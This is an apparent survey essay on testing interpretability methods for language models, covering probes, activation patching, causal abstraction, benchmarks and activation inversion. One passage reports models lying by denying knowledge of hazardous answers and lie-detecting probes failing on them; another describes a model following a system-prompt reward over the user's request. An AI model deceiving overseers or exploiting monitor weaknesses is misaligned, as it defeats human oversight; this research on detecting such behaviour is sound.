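Nobody knows H(y | h) for a real language model, so a probe's loss doesn't show how far its predicted probabilities are from the target posterior. But H(y | h) is the same for every probe tested on the same activations and labels, so the probe with the lower expected loss is closer to the target posterior on average. Researchers can therefore compare probes without calculating that posterior.

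This makes probing the closest of the four rivals to belief matching, but it differs in two ways. In probing, nobody reads an explanation, so the result can't show whether a sentence would give a person the right belief. The researcher also has to choose the question in advance and find labelled examples. To check the claim that a couplet contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", they would need a probe for that phrase.

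Researchers choose what a probe tests for, which can help. For example, Denamganaï's linear probe detected the influence of a hint that NLA explanations never mentioned. But probes miss anything researchers didn't think to test for, such as Opus 4.6's replies in Russian.

### Beyond the training data

A probe can also detect something other than what the researcher intended. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier probes for whether a statement is true failed on simple negations, possibly because they had learned something that was only correlated with truth in their training data.

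Probes for lying can fail badly. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which models sometimes deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question that they can answer. The benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these cases, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe on the middle layer usually rated the lies as more deceptive, but it flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

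In nearly all these lies, the model denies knowing the answer, so a detector can do well by recognising the wording. To rule this out, Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest answers that both read "I do not know the answer." They also built a detector from the difference between the model's activations on questions it can answer and on questions nobody can. This detector separated the lies from the identically worded honest answers on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

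In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's output is reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, one of the best probes scored 0.63 for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B when the training and test data matched, and 0.26 to 0.46 on other kinds of data. The probability Llama assigned to its own answer, which requires no probe training, scored 0.57.

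The information hadn't disappeared, since linear probes did well again after retraining on the new data. What had changed was how the activations related to correctness. But a lower score doesn't always mean this. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

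Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The new data contained less information, and the activations captured about the same share of it as before. Garg also re-examined four well-known studies of language models and found that the text alone largely explained some of their results.

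Other probes have done better. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and successfully reused them on later versions of those models. The probes still flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, but that new designs and more varied training data helped. For lies, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that matching probes to types of deception was more promising than using a single universal probe.

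Accuracy on one dataset is weak evidence that a probe decodes the property it is named after. The evidence is stronger if the probe still works when researchers change the topic, wording and length of the inputs, and if it outperforms a classifier given only the text.

### Content the model never uses

As with B, even a well-named, robust probe can find something that plays no part in the model's answer. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy created this situation on purpose by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes could still read tense from the networks' vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, about as well as when the training data included other tenses. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with.

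Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether BERT uses the information that probes decode. They deleted from its activations the directions that linear probes relied on. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting this information left BERT's word predictions as accurate as before, at about 94%. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information, which a probe could read with 90% accuracy, cut BERT's accuracy to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%, so losing part of the vector doesn't explain most of the drop.

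Readers can also make the opposite error of assuming that a vector doesn't affect a model's answer because a probe recovers little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, swapping certain vectors changed the model's answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

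## Changing the activation to see what the model uses

A probe can find content in an activation, but to learn whether the model uses that content, researchers have to change it and observe the output. On this view, an interpretation is right only if changing the content it describes changes the output as predicted. By this test, it is right to say that the three-bit model's output depends on A, but wrong to say that it depends on B.

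Setting the activation to zero is the obvious change, and it deletes everything in the activation at once. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", the activation may hold the landmark, the language of the text and the fact that a location comes next. If zeroing it makes the model answer wrongly, the loss of any of these could be the reason.

### Copying from one run to another

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation with one from a similar input, so that only the difference between the two inputs changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure:

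1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same place.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other places in the model.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language of the text, but not where it represents the landmark.

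A researcher who copies activations in only one direction can miss components that matter. Suppose the model answers correctly on a "clean" prompt but not on a "corrupted" one. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the correct answer depends on the original, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. If the answer requires two components together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. If either component is enough, restoring one fixes the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't break it.

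There are several ways to measure the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities, so here the measure is

logit(Rome) − logit(Paris)

Contributions from different components roughly add up on this scale, which isn't true of probabilities. If there are only two possible answers, adding 2 to the difference raises the probability of "Rome" from 50% to 88%, but it raises a probability of 99% to only 99.9%.

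The logit difference can mislead when a patch damages the model. If the model strongly prefers "Paris", anything that scrambles its output brings the difference closer to zero and looks like progress towards "Rome". The KL divergence between two outputs covers every possible next token, so it detects the damage, but it also detects changes unrelated to the question. Researchers can also count how often the model's top answer matches the expected one, but this misses patches that shift the scores without changing the top answer.

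All three measures compare outputs. Belief matching also uses KL divergence, but it compares a reader's beliefs about the input with the target posterior. The result of patching doesn't depend on what anyone would believe after reading the interpretation.

### Testing an algorithm

An interchange intervention uses patching to test a claim about the steps of a computation. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the researcher runs the model on a base input while fixing some part of the model to the value it would have for a different input, called the source input.

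Suppose a network is given two pairs of pictures and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One interpretation is that it computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The base input is two squares and two smiley faces, so the answer is "yes". In the source input, the left pair is a square and a circle. If we run this algorithm on the base input but take its result for the left pair from the source input, the answer becomes "no". The researcher then copies the corresponding part of the network's activation from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network also answers "no".

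Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs but has an IIA of only 81.25%. The algorithm has two intermediate variables and there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so the network does not reach its answers entirely in the way the algorithm does.

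An average like this may also hide differences between inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tests swaps between all pairs of sampled inputs, in both directions, and groups together the inputs for which the swaps work. A researcher can then see which inputs an interpretation holds for.

Networks rarely store a variable in a few activation entries used for nothing else. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activation so that the variable can lie along any set of directions. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, until swaps along those directions produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

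Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests what an interpretation treats as irrelevant. It replaces activations with others that are equivalent according to the interpretation. If the interpretation is right, the output should stay the same. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words.

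If that is the whole mechanism, we can take the head's contribution from a run on "Nobel" followed by a random word. We can take the neuron's direct input from "Peace" from a run on a random word followed by "Peace", and everything else from unrelated text. The score is how much of the model's performance remains after these replacements.

An interpretation that treats no two inputs as equivalent would leave nothing to replace, so it would pass without explaining anything. The score means little, then, without a measure of how much the interpretation rules out. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly argue that a circuit recovering 80% of performance with 1% of a model's components is more impressive than one recovering 90% with 10%.

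### From rabbit to mouse

An NLA's explanation isn't an algorithm, but the reconstructor can turn an edit to the text into an edit to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot:

1. In the explanation of the activation at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one.
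3. They subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one to get a vector Δ.
4. They added Δ, rescaled, to the real activation h, and Opus 4.6 wrote the next line.

The new activation was

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. Using the difference between two reconstructions has the advantage that any errors they share cancel out.

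Opus wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" without the edit, and one line with the edit was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". "Rabbit" no longer appeared once α reached 0.5, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of only about 50%. Fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", and some were incoherent, with phrases like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

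This is decent evidence that the activation at the line break affects a rhyme several words later, and that the reconstructor links the words "rabbit" and "mouse" to directions that affect the rhyme. It is much weaker evidence for the explanation as a whole. The false claim about the white jacket appears in both versions, so subtracting one reconstruction from the other should cancel most of its effect. The experiment also tests the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. If a researcher had made up two sentences about a rabbit and a mouse, the reconstructor might have produced a similar vector from them.

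Another worry is that a mouse-related vector may simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever Opus had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this with a case in which a system prompt rewards even numbers, the user asks for an odd one, and Opus almost always gives an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations raised the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. Since the edit doesn't name a number to output, this is better evidence that the explanation describes something Opus uses. But the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Opus's public interface.

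A failed edit barely counts against a claim, though a successful one supports it. Opus's rhyme didn't change when the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. The plan to rhyme might matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction might be poor. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

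### Activations the model would never produce

Patching assumes that the altered activation is one the model could have produced. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this assumption fails. Suppose a model's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1. Replacing the second number in one natural activation, (1, 0), with the second number from another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Enough swaps will produce a point outside almost any shape other than a box lined up with the axes.

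Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in three common methods, including DAS. With each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

This is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part. But an unnatural activation can also switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. If that pathway produces the expected output, the experiment confirms a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary processing. The rabbit edit may carry this risk, since it adds a vector at least half as long as the activation.

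One response is to stay close to real inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns against corrupting prompts with random noise that the model was not trained on, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupted prompts made of ordinary text. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for producing activations that diverge from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced this divergence without lowering accuracy, though they present it only as a first step.

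### Backup components

A correct interpretation can also fail the test because another component compensates for the one the researcher changed. In a standard example, the model should complete "When Mary and John were in the shop, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name to the output. If researchers disable one of these heads, backup heads that normally contribute little copy the name instead.

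Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A head then looks less than a third as important as it is, though the effect is usually still large enough to notice. Patching several heads together can reveal the rest, but even ten heads have 1,023 possible combinations. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a method for finding circuits that accounts for these interactions.

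### When almost any algorithm fits

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any reversible function to match a network to an algorithm, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The proof rests on some further assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

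Roughly, if each activation identifies its input, a flexible enough function can act as a lookup table. It can look up the algorithm's output for that input and supply an activation that makes the network produce the same output. The function, rather than the network, then implements the algorithm.

The experiments go beyond the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% with language models that had random weights. Rotations came close to a perfect match only after the models were trained, and the match improved roughly in step with the models' own accuracy. So intervening on the model doesn't remove the problem of powerful probes.

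Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but think it shows less than it seems to. They argue that such a network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the function lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and that a contrived function is unlikely to help with that. A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. IIA was low when they trained the function on one set of names and tested it on another.

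The reply gives researchers a useful check but doesn't specify which functions to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the kind of system and task.

Restricting the search to rotations doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares DAS with copying the whole activation, which shows how large an effect the network produces by itself. Of the 16,489 places inside the networks where DAS had a significantly larger effect, it was also significantly more accurate at 8,800. At those 8,800, at least some of the apparent success came from the search. In most of the other cases, accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed that the effect was larger than the network's own.

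*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this may not show where the network represents each variable.

### Benchmark results

*MIB* (2025) introduced a shared benchmark for causal methods. It covers algorithms and sets of components, not texts like an NLA's. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition based on it. These are the IIA scores, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer for each method:

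| Variable | Whole activation | Sparse autoencoder features | DAS | Non-linear version of DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 62 | 72 | 83 | 89 |
| A city's country | 53 | 57 | 64 | 78 |
| The carried 1 in addition | 45 | 55 | 65 | not entered |
| Position of the right answer in a quiz | 68 | 65 | 91 | 94 |

DAS beats copying the whole activation in every row. This could happen without inflated effects, because copying everything also carries over facts that should stay the same, such as the city's language when only its continent should change. The non-linear version does best wherever it was entered, but Arad and colleagues warn that it needs further checks because such methods can find variables that the model doesn't have.

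The benchmark also scores circuits, which are sets of components that supposedly produce a behaviour. Everything outside the circuit receives activations from a different input, and the score starts from

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is a logit difference. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. One summary measure, CPR, adds up this ratio over circuits of different sizes, and higher is better. The other, CMD, adds up the ratio's distance from 1, and lower is better.

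For GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, the best CMD in the competition was 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The best CPR was 2.43, which is possible only if some circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A circuit can do this by leaving out heads that normally lower the right answer's score.

Many of the competing methods use gradients to estimate the effects of patches, because running every patch is slow. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that a common estimate understated the effect of one important head by a factor of 4.4. The paper's correction improved both CPR and CMD in five of six settings.

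Which method ranks higher can depend on the measure. In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* reported first place on the official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6. A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* compared its own method with Matryoshka attribution on twelve combinations of model and task. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model. On a total based on CMD, it scored 1.0 out of a possible 12, and the new method scored 9.1. Arad and colleagues suggest CMD for researchers who want to explain everything the model does to produce a behaviour. CMD treats a circuit that outperforms the model as a poor explanation of it.

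## Which posterior an activation supports

In the three-bit model, the target posterior leaves C uncertain because the activation doesn't store it. For a language model, applying Bayes' rule exactly to an activation usually leaves no uncertainty about the text, even though a few thousand numbers have to represent pages of it.

### Every prompt has its own vector

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost never produce the same vector. Their theorem covers the vector at a prompt's last token after the final layer, and it has four conditions:

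- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Its vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every step of the computation is smooth in a strict mathematical sense, which rules out sharp corners and rounding.
- The model's parameters start at random values from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
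- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, the probability that any two prompts share a vector is zero. The squared distance between two prompts' vectors is a function of the model's parameters, and a function this smooth is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing on it. It isn't zero everywhere, because Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters that separate the two prompts. Training doesn't create collisions either, because a training step doesn't squash a region with volume into a thin set.

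The researchers also searched for collisions among 100,000 real prompts (about 5 billion pairs) and found none in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. So the result seems to hold in the middle layers too, where most of the explanations come from.

Rounding limits how many prompts can have distinct activations. An activation of 3,584 numbers at 16 bits each has 57,344 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,400 tokens than possible activations, so some of these prompts must share an activation. But nearly all of them are gibberish, so this gives little reason to expect two ordinary texts to share one.

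### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also recover prompts with an algorithm called SIPIT. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and repeats the process for each later token. On GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, it recovered every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search method to study how hard recovery is. For each position, they started with an arbitrary vector in place of the token and adjusted it until the model's output vector matched the target. They then looked up the nearest real tokens and tested them in turn. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, they recovered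 97.5%, at 27.5 seconds per token.

Most of the errors were near misses on very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose vectors are close together. Names and technical terms were easier to recover. On 100 prompts of the same kind, SIPIT recovered every token, at 0.65 seconds per token, so the errors came from the search method rather than from missing information.

Both methods use the vectors at every token, and the tests used short prompts. The theorem implies that the last vector is enough in principle to recover the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. Someone with a single activation from the middle of a long document therefore can't simply read the document off it. However, the posterior given by Bayes' rule doesn't depend on how long it takes to calculate.

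### A perfect score for copying

If only one text could have produced an activation, the target posterior gives that text a probability of 1, whatever the prior. (For an activation in the middle of a document, this means the text up to that token.) The KL divergence that Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs then reduces to a single term:

KL = log(1 / P(x* | e))

Here x* is the actual text and P(x* | e) is the probability the reader assigns to it after reading the explanation e. An explanation that copies the text scores a perfect 0. "This is a recipe for lemon cake" scores badly because it leaves the reader with a vast number of possible recipes.

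Penalizing length would discourage copying, but the target would still not depend on anything the model does. It is the same at every layer, and even for a model with random parameters, because the theorem applies before training as well as after it.

A useful target has to ignore differences that are too small to matter. To see the problem on a small scale, suppose that the three-bit model's activation now contains a faint trace of C:

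activation = (A, B, 0.01 × C)

The input 110 gives (1, 1, 0) and 111 gives (1, 1, 0.01). Because these vectors differ, the exact posterior for (1, 1, 0) assigns probability 1 to the input 110. "A is 1 and B is 1" used to be a perfect explanation, but its divergence from the target is now 0.69 because of a 0.01 difference that doesn't affect the model's output.

### Adding noise

The random noise that Andreas and colleagues added to messages in the 2017 games was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With noise, many inputs could have produced the same vector, and the target becomes

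P(x | v) ∝ P(x) × exp(−‖v − h(x)‖² / 2σ²)

where v is the vector that arrives, h(x) is the noiseless vector for input x, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Inputs with vectors much further than σ from v get very little probability.

The table shows the result for the three-bit model with its trace of C, when the vector (1, 1, 0) arrives:

| σ | Probability that A and B are both 1 | Probability that C is 0 |
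|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 99.2% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 50.0% |

At 0.3, the target is close to what it was before the trace appeared. At 0.001, the best explanation is a copy of the input. At 1, even A and B are in doubt.

In the games, σ was part of the training as well as the analysis. The listening network received noisy messages during training, so differences much smaller than 0.3 were hard for it to use. A language model passes its activations from layer to layer without added noise, so a researcher has to choose σ. The researcher could measure how much noise the later layers tolerate before the output changes, but those layers may tolerate more in some directions than in others. Choosing σ this way would also make the target depend on how the model uses the activation.

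### InversionView

Another approach is to count inputs as equivalent if their activations are close together. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the ε-preimage of an activation z as

{x in X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

where f(x) is the activation that x produces, D measures distance, ε is a threshold and X is the set of inputs under consideration. Whatever these inputs have in common is the information in the activation. If they are all sentences about John, but John is on leave in one and has a dog in another, the activation encodes John and not what he is doing.

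Huang and colleagues inspect samples from this set by eye, but the set also defines a target posterior. Inputs in the set keep their prior probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, and all other inputs get a probability of 0.

The set is usually too large to list, so the researchers train a decoder, a small transformer that receives an activation and tries to write the input it came from. To get a range of inputs instead of the original over and over, they make the decoder's choices more random and add noise to the activation. Then they check the samples in two ways:

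- For correctness, they run every sample through the original model and measure how far its activation is from z. A sample outside the threshold can't pass as a member of the set.
- For completeness, they check that the decoder isn't missing whole groups of inputs. If it never wrote sentences about Mary, the activation would seem to encode John even if it didn't.

Completeness is harder to establish. For a model that adds three-digit numbers, researchers checked all 810,000 possible inputs for each of eight activations and found that every input in the ε-preimage had a reasonable chance of appearing among the samples, especially with the extra randomness. Nobody could check every possible input for ordinary text, so researchers have to think of inputs that would contradict their interpretation and check that these fall outside the threshold.

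The clearest example is a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should output 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. Huang and colleagues took an input whose query letter is "g", which occurs three times, and traced the information through the model with ε = 0.1.

At the "g" after the bar, midway through the first layer, the ε-preimage contains only inputs where the queried letter is "g", but the count may be 3 or 4. By the end of the layer, the count is always 3. In the second layer, the model copies information to the colon, where it will produce its answer. The inputs in the ε-preimage there still have a count of 3, but the queried letter is "c", "m" or another letter, so the model has kept the count and mostly discarded the letter. The exact posterior would not show this, because it gives the original input a probability of 1 at all three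 places.

### How the choices change the answer

The threshold matters a great deal. For one attention head in the addition model, and the sum 550 + 737, Huang and colleagues found that the inputs had less and less in common as the threshold rose:

| Threshold | What the inputs have in common |
|---|---|
| Below 0.009 | The first number begins with 5 and the second with 7 |
| From 0.009 to just below 0.073 | One number begins with 5 and the other with 7 |
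| About 0.13 | One number begins with 5 |

They argue that these conclusions agree with each other and differ only in detail. That is a good answer if the aim is to suggest hypotheses that a researcher can then test by intervention. It is less satisfactory if the ε-preimage is the standard for scoring explanations, because an explanation that is perfect at one threshold is too vague or too specific at another.

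The way they chose the threshold also creates a problem for scoring. They tried different values of ε and settled on ones where they could read coherent concepts from the samples. If we choose a target because it has a tidy description, tidy descriptions will score well against it.

Causal intervention can help to choose the threshold. At the plus sign in the addition model, the activations nearest to that of "982+" come from numbers that also begin with 98, so with a tiny threshold the activation seems to encode those digits. But no two activations at that position are more than 0.0184 apart, so a threshold of ε = 0.1 includes every input, and the activation seems to encode nothing. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs barely changed the output, which supports the larger threshold.

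Distance can mislead, though, as the letter-counting model shows. Midway through its first layer, counts of 3 and 4 are both within the threshold, which would normally mean that the difference between them is lost. Yet the next step separates them, and the model answers correctly. Because a later step can amplify a small difference, a threshold that seems reasonable may discard a difference the model goes on to use.

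The interpretation also depends on how distance is measured. On the sentences about Mary and John, Huang and colleagues used cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, and found that one of GPT-2's heads clearly encoded the name that should come next. With Euclidean distance, which also counts differences in length, the same threshold of 0.1 gave few or no samples for many activations, and they had to raise it to 0.4 to reach the same interpretation. Both measures treat every entry of the activation alike. In the three-bit model, a measure that multiplied differences in the last entry by 100 would make the trace of C as important as A.

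The set of inputs also affects how informative an activation is. InversionView found almost no information in another of GPT-2's heads, although earlier work had shown that the head affects the answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the head may detect that a sentence has two names and repeats one of them. Every sentence in their set fits this pattern, so detecting it doesn't rule out any of them. The same activation might be very informative if the inputs were ordinary text.

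An activation by itself doesn't determine which posterior it supports. Anyone who scores explanations by belief matching has to define the target posterior by stating how finely to distinguish activations, how to measure distance, and which inputs to include. Two researchers who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same explanation without either making a mistake.

### Inversion on larger models

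Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one:

P(x; z) ∝ k(D(f(x), z) / ε)

The function k falls as the distance grows. If k is 1 up to the threshold and 0 beyond it, the result is InversionView's ε-preimage, with every input in it weighted equally. If k is a Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean, the result is the posterior from the noise formula with equal priors. So this kind of target can be described in terms of either noise or distance.

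The formula leaves out the prior, but Luo and colleagues train a generator on inputs drawn from one, so common inputs still get more weight. During training, they add noise with the same shape as k to the activations. Without this noise, the generator tended to memorise which input belonged to which activation, so the copying problem arose in practice too.

Their generator is also more accurate. On the sentences about Mary and John, 3.5% of its samples fell outside the threshold on average, compared with 10.2% for InversionView's decoder. For the worst attention head, the figures were 31.7% and 60.5%.

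The test for whether an activation encodes a particular feature is how often the generated inputs share that feature with the original input. In prompts that ask Gemma-2-2B to translate a word, the attention outputs encode the task, such as English to French, from about layer 13, but encode the word only from about layer 16. But a high rate can also come from the prior. If 90% of all inputs have a feature, samples unrelated to the activation will usually have it too.

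The method works reliably only on inputs of a few tens of tokens, and Luo and colleagues tested it on narrow families of prompts. It doesn't yet provide a target for methods like NLAs, which explain activations from much longer and more varied texts.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) extends inversion to Qwen3.6-27B and ordinary web text. It uses reinforcement learning to train a text generator, rewarding it for the cosine similarity between a given activation and those its text produces. With the average activation subtracted, the similarity was 0.80 for a single attempt and 0.87 for the best of 64, compared with 0.60 for the best match in a search through 10 million tokens of existing text.

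Anyone can check these texts by running the model on them, which isn't true of an NLA's explanations. But the generator is rewarded only for closeness, so one that always wrote the same excellent match would score as well as one that wrote many different ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that their samples are less diverse than examples from real text. In InversionView's terms, the method checks correctness but doesn't encourage completeness. It finds inputs that should get some probability but doesn't estimate how much each should get.

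### Limiting the decoder

A researcher can also avoid choosing a threshold by targeting the best posterior that a restricted class of decoders can extract, an idea that follows the definition of usable information. Huang and colleagues point out that a perfect decoder would recover even a token with an attention weight of 0.0001. Their actual decoder can't detect such tiny differences, so its probabilities are already spread over several inputs.

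One advantage is that the decoder learns from data which differences between activations help identify the input, instead of treating every entry of the activation alike. But the target now depends on the decoder's size and training. As decoders improve, the target moves towards the exact posterior, and an explanation that was faithful under an older decoder becomes too vague. A decoder's limits may also have little to do with the model's, just as a probe can find information that the model never uses.

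### Networks with a known posterior

These difficulties are easier to study where researchers can calculate the right beliefs exactly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the state.

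If η is the observer's list of probabilities for the states, then after symbol x it becomes

η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

where T(x) is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. This is Bayes' rule combined with the chance that the state has changed.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. With the settings in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), each state has a different symbol that it emits 85% of the time, and the process stays in the same state 90% of the time. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees one symbol should be 85% sure of the matching state. If the next symbol is the same, the observer should be 97.5% sure.

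The copying problem doesn't arise here, because the posterior is about the hidden state rather than the input. The activation may still identify the whole sequence of symbols, but the sequence doesn't identify the state. The exact target for two identical symbols is 97.5%, without any noise or threshold.

This target still depends only on the input, so it isn't evidence that the network has computed anything. To test whether it had, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64-number activations to the correct beliefs. The beliefs for Mess3 form an intricate fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the map recovered it closely. The map also worked when fitted on 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. The fit improved as the network trained and collapsed when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

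Another process has 36 possible beliefs, and the network represented those beliefs differently even though many of them lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between its representations closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine the activations from all the layers to see this, because the final layer alone didn't represent the beliefs well.

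Later work makes these tests more demanding. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) gives the network a new hidden Markov model with every sequence, described in a short header, so the network can't memorise the beliefs for one process. *Pretty Linear Liars* points out that Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses the directions they found, and investigates this in the same network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes one such test, which replaces an activation with a typical one for another state and compares the output with the exact answer.

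*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer to real language. A hidden variable with eight values steers the text a teacher model writes, and a student model learns from that text alone. A linear map could recover the correct beliefs about the variable from the student's activations, though with more noise than an ideal observer would have. A comparison model that had seen the eight values just as often, but hadn't learned how one leads to the next, had an R² only about 0.08 lower. So most of the student's success probably came from recognising the current value, and only a little from tracking how it changes.

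Researchers could test an explanation method the same way. They could give a reader the explanation of one of the student's activations, ask for the probability of each of the eight values, and compare the answers with the ideal observer's. This would test only what the reader learns about the variable the researchers planted, and the explanation could still be wrong about everything else in the text.

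## How to measure the distance between two beliefs

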